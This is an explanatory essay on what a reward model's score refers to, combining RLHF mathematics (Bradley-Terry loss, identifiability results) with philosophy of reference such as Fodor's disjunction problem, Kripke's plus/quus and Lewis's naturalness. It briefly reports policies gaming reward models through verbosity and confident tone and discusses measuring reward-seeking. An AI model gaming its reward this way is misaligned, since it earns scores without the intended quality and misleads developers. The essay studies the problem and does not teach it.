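# What a reward model's score refers to, and how to tell whether it is the intended property

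## How a reward model is trained, and what it means for its score to refer to a property

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a number, its score, to an output of another AI system. Developers train the reward model on judgments that people or AI systems have made of earlier outputs, then use its scores to train the other system to produce outputs that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have relied on it heavily because it lets them train for qualities, such as helpfulness, that are hard to write as a formula.

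Developers usually collect the judgments with some quality in mind. For example, they may want the score to be high when an answer is accurate, or when a summary is faithful to its source. Training does not guarantee this, because evaluators like answers for many reasons, and a score that predicts their liking may vary with properties the developers never intended. We can therefore ask which property of outputs a given score is about, and what evidence would show this. Philosophers have long asked the same question about thoughts and signals, and they call the relation between a signal and what it is about reference, or representation.

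### From preferences to a number

Suppose a developer is building an assistant that answers factual questions and wants the reward model's score to refer to accuracy, which is then the intended property. The developer collects prompts and has a language model produce two answers to each. For the question "When did the Suez Canal open?", one answer might be "1869", which is right, and the other a fluent paragraph on the canal's history that gives 1859, the year digging began. An evaluator, either a person or an AI system, compares the two and records which is better. This recorded preference is the label. An evaluator who knows the date will prefer the short answer, but one who doesn't may well prefer the paragraph.

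The reward model itself starts out as a pretrained language model, the base model. In the most common design, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, the developer adds a small linear layer that turns the base model's final internal state, after it has processed a prompt x and an output y, into a single number r(x, y). A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, connects this number to the labels. It assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score gives

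P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the two answers have equal scores, the formula gives a probability of one half. If the first scores 2 points higher, it gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the data. The loss on a comparison is about 0.13 if the evaluator chose the answer that is 2 points ahead. If the evaluator chose the other answer, the loss is about 2.13, and repeated updates would push the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other.

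This calculation uses only the text of the prompt and answers, plus one bit per pair recording which answer the evaluator chose. It leaves out accuracy, the evaluator's reasons, and usually the strength of the preference. Lambert notes that when evaluators rate answers on a scale, most developers reduce the ratings to a winner and a loser; Meta used the size of the gap between ratings to train Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns. Because the formula contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, some shifts in the scores are also undetectable from the labels.

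The developer then uses the finished reward model to train a policy, the system that will answer users. The policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is to maximize the average score minus a penalty, β · KL(policy ‖ reference model), where KL measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of an earlier model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. In older uses of reinforcement learning, a game or a physical system supplied the reward. Here the reward model supplies it, so training strengthens whatever property the score tracks.

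### AI evaluators and written criteria

Much current practice departs from this simple design. *RubricBench* (2026) describes a shift from models that output a single number to generative reward models, which write out an assessment before giving a verdict, and then to rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the general form of a rubric score as a weighted sum, r(x, y) = Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y), where cₖ is a criterion such as correctness or clarity, s is the score on that criterion, and wₖ is its weight. Some rubrics apply to only one prompt, while others, called constitutions, state principles for all prompts.

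AI systems now supply many of the judgments too. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it wrote that Claude uses the document to construct training data, including rankings of possible responses. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek stopped using conventional scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, it had the model under training also act as the judge, using rubric-guided data and only a small set of human annotations. Lambert, however, finds that generative reward models tend to trail conventional ones on benchmarks built for reward models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes using rule-based checkers for logic and code, a rubric-based judge for research reports, and a generative reward model for tasks without a checkable answer. Its developers trained the generative reward model on preference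 pairs with much the same loss as above.

A written rubric establishes what the developers meant, but it doesn't settle what the score refers to. In the criterion "the answer is accurate", the word "accurate" has its ordinary English meaning, but the judge model that processes the criterion and the answer may still give higher scores to wrong answers in a confident style. Shan and Shao point out that a rubric's wording, formatting and output schema can all affect the scores, which suggests that the English meaning of the criteria doesn't fix them. A written justification doesn't help much either, since according to *RubricBench* generative judges without explicit constraints often fabricate critiques to justify a biased verdict. *RubricBench* also argues that rubrics work better when they break a vague notion of quality into items one can verify, such as yes-or-no checks. For the Suez question,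 "gives the year 1869" leaves a judge little room for interpretation, but most questions that people bring to an assistant have no such item ready in advance.

For the question-answering assistant, two properties that the score might refer to instead of accuracy are especially important: length and convincingness, meaning an answer's tendency to make a reader believe it. Both are current concerns. *RubricBench* lists verbosity and superficial tone among the features that policies have exploited to gain reward without improving quality. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports that a length penalty in its generative reward model limited excessive growth in answer length during training.

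### What a theory of reference has to deliver

A theory of what a score refers to must pick out a specific property, such as accuracy rather than convincingness. It must also allow for misrepresentation, where the score is high though the output lacks the property, or low though the output has it. Whether a score misrepresents an output depends on which property the score refers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this with a belief that today is sunny. Whether the belief is true depends on the weather, but also on its being a belief about sunshine, since a belief that today is hot might differ in truth value in the same weather. Similarly, a high score for the paragraph that dates the canal to 1859 misrepresents the paragraph if the score refers to accuracy, but may be correct if it refers to convincingness.

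The obvious first theory, that a score refers to whatever property it correlates with, has trouble explaining error. Philosophers tried the corresponding theory for thoughts, and it failed for this reason. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, retell the philosopher Jerry Fodor's standard example. Some brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light. Intuitively, the person who sees the horse has mistaken it for a dog. Yet the state correlates better with "dog, or horse in poor light" than with "dog", and if that is what the state refers to, the person has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

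Landau and Keren make this argument about the internal states of neural networks, and Fodor makes it about minds, but it applies to scores with little change. Imagine a reward model that gives high scores to 900 accurate answers and to 100 inaccurate but convincing ones, and low scores to every other answer in the test set. High scores correlate fairly well with accuracy, but they correlate perfectly with the property of being either accurate or convincingly wrong. If a score refers to whatever it correlates with best, it refers to this disjunctive property, and the high scores for the 100 inaccurate answers are no longer errors. If the theory requires only a good correlate, accuracy qualifies, but length and convincingness may qualify too, and the theory gives no reason to choose among them.

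More refined notions of correlation do not obviously help. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. On that notion, a wrong answer's high score cannot carry the information that the answer is accurate, so an account that simply equated reference with carrying information would rule out misrepresentation by definition. Dretske himself did not simply equate the two, and other notions of information may not require truth. Requiring that the property cause the signal leaves a similar difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a symbol caused by both dogs and blows to the head, where one still has to explain why the symbol refers only to dogs.

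We can easily call the 100 high scores mistakes if we measure them against what the developers wanted. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue written for researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks, describes an image classifier that labels a raccoon a cat. One speaker remarks that we can call this an error because we supply the standard that the classifier should pick out cats. Theories of reference have the harder aim of finding a standard in facts about the signal itself, such as its causes or, on functional accounts, what it was selected or is used to indicate.

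### Reference, reliability, and what the policy pursues

What a score refers to differs from how reliable it is. A score could refer to accuracy and still be a poor guide to it, just as a thermometer that is off by three degrees still measures temperature. It could also refer to convincingness and track it almost perfectly. Benchmarks for reward models mostly measure reliability. In some of them, Lambert explains, researchers check the model's choices in domains with known true answers. A result of 95% on such a test would show that the score usually agrees with the correct answers on those items. It would not show whether the remaining 5% misrepresent accuracy or correctly represent some other property, and it would show little about answers unlike those in the test.

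What a trained policy pursues is a separate question from what the reward model's score refers to. A policy trained on reward does not necessarily want reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that a model can reliably act in ways that earn high reward without reasoning about the reward process or representing reward internally. The paper counts a policy as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader or the reward process and its behavior depends on beliefs about that process. It adds that reward-seeking and the intended kind of behavior typically look alike from outside. For example, an assistant trained on a score for convincingness might have acquired a habit of writing long, confident paragraphs without representing the reward model at all. Or it might have learned to look up the facts, because convincing answers and accurate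 ones coincided so often on its training questions. The policy's behavior is some evidence about which outputs scored well in training, but one cannot infer what the score refers to from the policy's aims, or those aims from the score.

### The view that the score refers to nothing

Perhaps it is a mistake to look for a referent at all. An engineer can say that the score is a number useful for training policies, and that saying what it is "about" adds nothing. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) come close to this view in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. They chose the term "reward model" because it matches the use of these models as an optimization target "rather than an accurate representation of human values". They do not argue that scores lack reference, but their description does not require it.

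This deflationary view has a good deal in its favor. The training algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring outputs whatever the scores are about, and it would do the same with random scores. Landau and Keren defend ordinary machine-learning talk of representation as useful engineering language, and such talk does not need an account of what fixes content. Philosophical theories of content may also be unable to refute the deflationist, because they assume something the deflationist does not grant. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics, the family of theories that explains content by function, says what determines the content of states in a system that is already organized to use content. These theories were not designed to explain how such organization first arises. Someone who doubts that a score represents anything can therefore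 accept what they say about content and deny that they apply to the score.

A commenter on the dialogue about interpretability offers another reply to the problem of error, one that keeps error but does without functions. A concept cannot be wrong, the commenter proposes, but the predictions someone makes with it can. For example, taking a cow for a horse is a mistake if it leads one to expect a horse when the light goes on. A reward model makes predictions of a sort, since the Bradley-Terry formula turns its scores into probabilities that an evaluator will prefer one answer to another. By this standard, the score is wrong only where it predicts the evaluator's choice badly, so scoring the paragraph with the wrong date higher is not an error if evaluators prefer that paragraph. This position is coherent, but it doesn't give the developer what they were after.

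One argument against deflationism is that reference helps explain what a system does. *Representation in large language models* (2025) attributes to the philosophers Nicholas Shea and Jacqueline Harding the idea that representing something should explain why a system succeeds at a task, and misrepresenting it should explain why the system fails. The paper rejects part of this view. It holds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, and it omits misrepresentation from its criteria for deciding whether a system represents. These philosophers therefore disagree about what a score would have to do to count as referring, and the mathematics of training doesn't rule out deflationism.

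She cannot dismiss the question of which property the score follows, meaning which changes to an answer move it, and where it diverges from accuracy. The developer needs to know this before letting a policy optimize the score, because optimization pushes the policy toward answers that score well, including any that score well for the wrong reason. If deflation is right, such an answer is a failure only by the developer's standard, and no fact about the score makes it a mistake. The same experiments would uncover it whether or not deflation is right.

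For the question-answering assistant, the first step is to list the properties that fit the preference data about as well as accuracy does. The second is to choose an account of what fixes reference, since an account based on evaluators' responses may pick out a different property from one based on the score's causes or its use. The third is to test the model by changing one feature of an answer at a time and observing the score, and by retraining on the same preferences from a different base model. The last is to ask whether the conclusion would have been the same with other evaluators, or in contexts other than those in which the labels were collected.

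## Listing the properties the training data leave open

The developer of the question-answering assistant can write each candidate property as a scoring rule, such as "2 points if the answer is accurate, 0 if not" or "0.02 points per word", and calculate how well that rule predicts the labels. The training data leave open any property whose rule predicts the labels about as well as the accuracy rule does.

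Some candidates are surface features of the text, such as length, headings or a confident tone. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to exploit surface cues because they predicted which answer the evaluator had chosen in its training data. A model that uses such cues is still doing the task it was trained to do. Other candidates concern the evaluators. Convincingness tends to fit the labels well because evaluators seldom choose an answer they don't believe, and their approval fits almost by definition. A developer can also combine properties, as in "accurate or convincingly wrong". The possible combinations are endless, so the developer will have to list only those they have some reason to take seriously.

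### Adding a constant for each prompt

The simplest thing the labels leave open is a shift in the scores. Take any score r(x, y) and add a function c(x) that depends only on the prompt. For example, c might add 5 points to every answer to a history question and subtract 5 from every answer to a medical one. Writing the new score as r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), we have for any two answers to the same prompt

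r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = [r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only this difference. The two scores therefore predict every preference with the same probability and have the same loss on any set of comparisons, however large. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, the zero level of the score is arbitrary for each prompt. This is because evaluators never compare answers to different prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites the classical result that, for a fixed list of items, comparisons determine the items' strengths up to one shared constant if chains of comparisons link every item to every other. Without links between prompts, each prompt has its own constant.

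This shift doesn't change which policy is best, because it adds the same amount to every answer to a given prompt. It matters when a developer compares scores across prompts. It also matters when combining reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, wanted to take the median of several models' scores, which is meaningless if each model has its own c(x). They added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. This sets the constant by convention and adds no information about the answers.

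Ratings of single answers can supply the missing information. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained reward models that differed only in whether they had a target for the average rating of each prompt's answers. They then used the scores to select the top 30% of answers from a pool covering many prompts. With the larger of their two base models, the version with the target selected answers that people had rated 0.118 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. The version without it was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt, with 76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%. A developer who takes a score of 3 to mean "accurate" is therefore assuming more than the comparisons support. At most, the comparisons could support a comparative property, such as being more accurate than other answers to the same question.

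### Accuracy and length in the same pairs

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the ranking of its answers, but scoring a rival property that fits the training data equally well can reverse it. Suppose that every training pair has one accurate and one inaccurate answer, that the accurate one is always 100 words longer, and that evaluators chose it 88% of the time. A rule that gives 2 points for accuracy puts the accurate answer 2 points ahead, so the predicted probability that evaluators choose it is σ(2) = 0.88. A rule that gives 0.02 points per word also puts it 100 × 0.02 = 2 points ahead, so the two rules have the same loss on every pair.

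If the correct answer to the Suez Canal question, "1869", is 100 words shorter than the paragraph with the wrong date, the accuracy rule still gives it a probability of 0.88, but the length rule scores it 2 points lower than the paragraph and gives it 0.12. Training data with no pair like this give no reason to expect one result over the other.

Any mixture of the two properties also fits the training pairs as long as a + 100b = 2, where a is the number of points for accuracy and b is the number of points per word.

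| Points for accuracy (a) | Points per word (b) | Probability for the accurate answer, training pairs | Same, when it is 100 words shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

More pairs of the same kind would give a better estimate of a + 100b but leave a and b as uncertain as before. Labels for pairs in which the accurate answer is shorter would give a − 100b, and the two equations together would determine both numbers. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports a similar result on pick-and-place tasks, where standard methods improved only marginally as the number of comparisons rose. The paper attributes this to the extra data reinforcing the methods' reliance on spurious features. Its own method, which also uses evaluators' stated reasons, still worked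 when 75% of the reasons were missing.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives a more general condition under which data can separate the relevant property from the features that accompany it. The data must come from several environments that differ only in the irrelevant features, while the relevant ones affect the reward in the same way throughout. The learner can then recover the relevant factor, up to a relabeling that loses no information. But the developer has to assume that the environments meet this condition, and comparison labels don't establish it. Length is easy to separate from accuracy because anyone can count words and write a short accurate answer. Convincingness is harder because evaluators will often label a convincing wrong answer as the better one, so collecting more labels may only add support for convincingness as the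 property being scored.

What training does recover is a fact about the labels. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss brings the model's predicted preferences as close as possible, on average, to the actual preference probabilities in the data. If some Bradley-Terry score fits those probabilities exactly, the best model matches them, but the guarantee covers only the kinds of pair that evaluators actually compare. For data in which the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are statistically independent, Pukdee and colleagues also give a formula for a suitable score:

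r(x, y) = log [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)],

where p₊ is the probability of the answer among chosen answers and p₋ its probability among rejected ones. If an answer is e² ≈ 7.4 times as common among the chosen as among the rejected, it scores 2. The formula gives that score whether evaluators chose the answer for its accuracy or for its length.

### What unlimited comparisons would determine

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much would remain open even with infinite data. It treats a data source as a function from reward functions to data, and groups together the reward functions that produce the same data. No learner can distinguish the members of a group from that source alone. This ambiguity is harmless if the developer only wants the best policy and every reward function in the group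 leads to the same one.

Skalse and colleagues consider a finite environment in which an agent moves between states and an evaluator compares stretches of its behavior. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the evaluator chooses the worse stretch more often when the two are close in total reward. If the evaluator compares every possible stretch, including single steps, the data determine the reward of every step that can occur. If the comparisons cover only whole runs from a starting state, reward can be shifted between earlier and later steps without changing the data, and the rewards of steps the agent can never reach stay open. An evaluator who never errs provides less information, because the size of a difference in reward can be inferred only from the error rate.

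For the assistant, this suggests that enough comparisons of every possible answer to a question would distinguish the accuracy rule from the length rule. But real datasets contain a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. Skalse and colleagues write that when a developer learns a reward in one environment and uses it in another with very different reachable states, the result will mostly depend on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. Eisenstein and colleagues found a milder version of this in practice, where reward models with nearly equal accuracy on familiar data diverged on unfamiliar data, especially if their base models differed.

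The theorems also assume that training uses the correct model of how the labels arise. A follow-up, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), drops this assumption. Let R\* be the true reward, f the process by which R\* is assumed in training to produce labels, and g the process that actually produces them. Training then yields a reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R\*). Suppose R\* is accuracy, and g includes the evaluators' preference for confident prose. If f leaves this preference out, R_H will have to include it to fit the labels. More data would make the fit more precise but would not remove the preference from R_H.

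### Inferring what evaluators want and how they err

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone is not enough to infer both what evaluators want and what their weaknesses are. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Any policy π is compatible with any reward function, because one possible planner produces π regardless of the reward.

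An evaluator who chooses the paragraph that dates the canal to 1859 may want accuracy but trust fluent writing too much, or she may want fluent writing and recognize it correctly. She may also want nothing and choose by reflex. She could even want inaccuracy but make the opposite of the usual mistakes, and so make the same choices.

These last two explanations seem absurd, but a preference for simple theories does not exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a pair (p, R). Reversing the sign of both parts of any sensible pair gives (−p, −R), which produces the same behavior and needs a program that is at most slightly longer. Pairs such as "no wants, and a planner that always does π" are close to the shortest possible, since they contain little beyond π. A sensible pair has to specify when and how strongly each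 bias acts, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue takes a lot of extra information.

Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the observer knows the person's policy and environment completely. Their result about program length holds only for programming languages that are "reasonable" in a sense they define, because in a contrived language the true pair could be the shortest. Their claim that sensible pairs are far from the simplest is a conjecture with qualitative support. The theorem that any reward function fits any behavior depends on neither the choice of language nor the conjecture. People often agree when they judge one another's wants and errors, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation.

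The developer can add assumptions of this kind. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses learning how behavior relates to reward from cases where the reward is already known. For the assistant, the developer could test evaluators on questions with established answers and measure how often confident prose misleads them. The developer must then assume that the evaluators make the same kinds of errors on questions without established answers.

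The same preference probability can have different explanations. If evaluators choose the accurate answer 60% of the time, they may care little about accuracy, or care a great deal and rarely check. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparison probabilities alone cannot separate reward from attention and default choices, and that a larger model or more labels of the same kind would not help. A probability of 50% might mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half the evaluators strongly favor one answer and half strongly favor the other. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise choices from annotators with different preferences do not identify how those preferences are distributed, and identifying the distribution would require rankings of three or more answers.

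### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke presents a puzzle that looks much like these. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

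Every sum you have done fits quus as well as plus. If you meant quus, the answer that matches your past meaning is 5. The skeptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the skeptic allows you perfect access to every fact about your mind and behavior, but claims that none of these facts would show that you meant addition by "plus". A general instruction in your head wouldn't settle it, since the instruction could also be interpreted deviantly. Kripke also rejects an appeal to the simplicity of addition. Simplicity helps in choosing between hypotheses when there is a fact for them to be about, and the skeptic denies that there is one. Kripke rejects an appeal to your dispositions to answer as well, because they are finite and include dispositions to make mistakes.

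The choice between length and accuracy, by contrast, is mostly a case of ordinary underdetermination, in which the evidence so far fits several hypotheses and further evidence can decide between them. The trained reward model gives definite scores to "1869" and to the paragraph, whether or not anyone has looked. A developer who runs the model on enough pairs of this kind will learn which rule it follows more closely.

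Kripke's problem concerns what that evidence can't settle. He wrote about speakers, so applying his argument to scores requires an invented example. Call an answer quaccurate if it is accurate and its prompt is under 1,000 words, or if it is convincing and its prompt is 1,000 words or more. Suppose all the training prompts were short, and tests then show the model giving high scores to convincing falsehoods on long prompts. The developer says the score refers to accuracy and is wrong on long prompts. A skeptic says it refers to quaccuracy and is right on all prompts. They agree about every score the model has given or would give, so no further test of its scores could show which of them is right.

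The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Paul Boghossian's remark that such arguments apply to anything with content, "whether it was mental or not". The skeptical conclusion is still much easier to accept for a reward model than for human speakers. Kripke calls the idea that nobody means anything by their words "insane and intolerable", but someone who already regards scores as mere numbers for training policies can agree without paradox that a score refers to neither accuracy nor quaccuracy.

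In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's puzzle to language models. They report that models with near-perfect results on additions of familiar length collapse on longer ones, and they conclude that success on a finite benchmark does not show that a model has acquired a rule. The collapse is ordinary evidence that can be found by testing longer sums, and Kripke's skeptic would grant it along with all other evidence. The paper comes closer to Kripke when it discusses his own solution, that a community's practice of correction determines which answers count as right. Barman and colleagues observe that a speaker takes part in that practice, whereas a benchmark is a fixed record of past judgments. A set of preference labels is also such a record.

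### Natural properties and inductive bias

The philosopher David Lewis gave a different reply to such puzzles in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), which discusses Hilary Putnam's argument that only our intention that what we say be true connects our words to their referents. If that were so, a sufficiently good theory could never be false, because almost any world would offer some assignment of referents that made it true. The same would hold for a reward model's scores, since some disjunctive property would always make them correct.

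Lewis's answer relies on a distinction between more and less natural properties, which he uses in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). Things that share a natural property really resemble one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* explains that, for Lewis, some properties are objectively more eligible as referents than others that would fit equally well, because they are more natural. Philosophers call this idea reference magnetism. For example, "green" refers to green and not to grue, the property of being green before a certain time and blue after it, even if all our uses of the word so far fit both. The slogan "meaning = use plus naturalness" is a simplification, and *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* calls it a fallible heuristic rather than Lewis's theory.

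Naturalness would probably favor accuracy over quaccuracy, and over the property of being either accurate or convincingly wrong. It would less clearly favor accuracy over length. All 200-word answers share an obvious feature, whereas a true answer about canals and a true answer about cooking share little except their relation to the facts. Naturalness may therefore favor length, the rival that worries the developer most.

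Williams's *Normative Reference Magnets* appeals to reasons instead of naturalness, and argues that the correct interpretation of a person is the one on which they respond best to good reasons for belief and action. Someone who has seen 500 green emeralds has reason to believe that all emeralds are green and, on a plausible theory of evidence, no reason to believe that they are all grue, so we should interpret them as believing that all emeralds are green. This approach might help in interpreting evaluators. It is harder to use for a reward model, because Williams starts from a subject's experiences and actions, and a reward model has no obvious equivalent of either.

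Inductive bias is a more promising substitute for naturalness because it belongs to the network. *Meta-Learning the Inductive Biases of Simple Neural Circuits* (2022) describes it as what selects certain explanations over others that fit the data similarly well, which is close to the role Lewis gives naturalness. A network biased toward length would learn to score length from the ambiguous pairs above, even if no label favored length over accuracy.

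Unlike naturalness, this bias differs from one network to another. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) reports that one architecture can have very different biases depending on its initial weights, and that quite different architectures can have the same bias. If bias fixed reference, the scores of two reward models with the same architecture and training labels could refer to different properties because the models' initial weights differed. A defender of this view might accept that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes a view on which naturalness is only a projection of human concerns, and *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* includes "parochial eligibility" among its possible repairs to Lewis's account. If eligibility can depend on the interpreter, perhaps it can depend on the network.

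The more serious problem is that inductive bias can leave little room for the scores to be wrong. Naturalness is independent of the signal, so a signal can refer to a natural property and sometimes miss it. Inductive bias, however, helps produce the scores. If it leads the network to score length, and we also use it to determine what the score refers to, then the low score for "1869" is correct, and so is nearly every other score the model gives. To replace naturalness, the bias would have to favor a property that the trained model tracks only imperfectly, as when a network tends toward accuracy but has seen too few examples to achieve it. We would then need a way to identify that property without inferring it from the scores.

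## Defining the property by evaluators' responses

Evaluators' responses offer a way to identify a property without looking at the scores, because evaluators would respond to answers in the same way even if nobody had trained a reward model. On a dispositional account, the property is an answer's tendency to produce a certain response in certain people. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, gives the general form of such accounts. Applied to answers, it reads:

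An answer has the property if and only if any evaluator of sort B who saw it under conditions C would give response R.

Redness is the usual example. B might be people with normal sight, C daylight, and R the experience of something looking red. A tomato in a dark cupboard is still red on this account, because it would look red in daylight.

### How Lewis, Smith and Johnston fill in the schema

In 1989 Michael Smith, David Lewis and Mark Johnston published three linked papers under the title *Dispositional Theories of Value*. The papers were about value and morality, not machine learning, but a developer who defines a property by evaluators' responses has to specify the same parts of the definition.

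In the summary of his paper, reprinted in 1999, Lewis defines a value as something we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value. He asks what valuing is, what sort of thing can be a value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds necessarily. *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan 2021) sets out several of Lewis's answers. To value something is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes she didn't does not value them. The ideal conditions are a kind of full imaginative acquaintance with the thing. "We" are the people who share the relevant dispositions, and if few do, a speaker may be speaking only for himself.

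Smith, whose topic is narrower, proposes that an action is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating in accordance with certain principles of reason. One such principle is that relieving someone's pain, when you can, is to that extent desirable. Smith thinks all rational creatures who deliberated this way would have the same desire. He points out that we are fairly content to differ about whether Turner or Pollock was the better painter, whereas in a moral disagreement we assume that at least one side is mistaken. He accepts that if there are no valid principles of this kind, every judgment of the form "this is right" is strictly false, unless we revise our idea of rightness.

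Johnston's general term "response-dependent" applies to concepts with a "conceptual dependence on or interdependence with concepts of our responses" in specified conditions (quoted in Yates 2008, *Response-Dependence*). This definition leaves B, C and R open. *Response-Dependence Theories* (Pettit 2005) also requires that one be able to specify the conditions independently, not merely as whatever conditions guarantee the right response.

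Now suppose the developer of the question-answering assistant hires forty people. Each sees a prompt and two answers side by side, has a page of guidelines and about three minutes, and clicks on the better answer. The schema then has these entries:

| Property | Evaluators (B) | Conditions (C) | Response (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value (Lewis) | "We", in the limit only the speaker | Full imaginative acquaintance | Desiring to desire it |
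| Rightness (Smith) | The agent, if rational | Deliberation by valid principles of reason | Desiring to do it |
| Redness | People with normal sight | Normal conditions | It looks red |
| Being the better answer | The forty people hired | Two answers on a screen, guidelines, three minutes | Clicking on it |

The label compares two answers, so the last row defines a relation between answers to the same prompt. In DeepSeek's setup, where the model being trained is also the judge, B is that model and C includes the rubric. C would also have to include the rubric's wording and formatting, because these can affect the verdict, as Shan and Shao observe.

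Developers often leave C partly blank. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) write that preference feedback is often inconsistent because the instructions are incomplete or the feedback comes from people with different aims. They propose choosing a context first and then judging the answers relative to it, which in the schema means filling in C before recording R.

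Filled in this way, the schema defines the property of being the answer these people would choose after three minutes, which is rather far from accuracy. If they had an hour and a library, the schema would define a different property, and the short answer "1869" might do better on it. An answer can also stop being the better one without any change to its text if the developer rewrites the guidelines, unless we adopt a rigid reading, which ties the property to the evaluators and guidelines that actually exist.

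### Constituting a property, detecting it, and fixing what a word names

An "if and only if" statement can be true without showing which side explains the other. Yates presents the philosopher Crispin Wright's contrast between square and red. Something is square if and only if it would look square to normal people in normal conditions, and the same holds for red. People's judgments of squareness reflect a fact that doesn't depend on those judgments, whereas their judgments of redness can be thought of as determining which things are red. Plato raised the same question when he asked whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them.

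Wright's test for telling these cases apart requires the equivalence to be a priori, meaning that we can know it without investigating the world. It also requires the conditions in the equivalence to be substantial, so they can't simply be "whatever it takes to judge correctly". That empty clause would make even the equivalence for "square" a priori. If the conditions are instead good lighting and a clear view, the equivalence for "square" may still be true, but we would have to investigate the world to know that.

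Wright doesn't discuss preference labels, but his test gives a fairly clear result for accuracy. It may well be true that an answer about the Suez Canal is accurate if and only if evaluators with a good encyclopedia and ten minutes would judge it accurate. But encyclopedias contain errors, and only investigation could show that this one is right about the canal. The evaluators therefore detect accuracy, and their judgment isn't what makes the answer accurate. The test gives a different result for a property such as being pleasant for these readers to read, which seems to be nothing more than being something they would enjoy reading under ordinary conditions.

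Yates distinguishes analyses in which R is a plain attitude, such as approval, from analyses in which R is a judgment that already contains the concept under analysis. If evaluators are asked "Which answer do you prefer?", R is a preference, and the schema can define a property without circularity. If they are asked "Which answer is more accurate?", R is a judgment about accuracy. Yates notes, in the case of goodness, that it is hard to see how such a judgment could have a definite content unless something had already determined which things are good. A developer who asks evaluators about accuracy therefore relies on a meaning of "accurate" that the labels did not create.

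Defining the property by an AI judge's responses may involve a wider circularity. The philosopher Alex Byrne, whom Yates cites, objects to defining a person's beliefs as whatever an interpreter would attribute to them, because the definition presupposes that the interpreter's own states have content. Explaining a score's reference by human judgments avoids this problem if we can take the content of those judgments for granted. If we explain it by another language model's judgments, we must also explain what gives those judgments their content.

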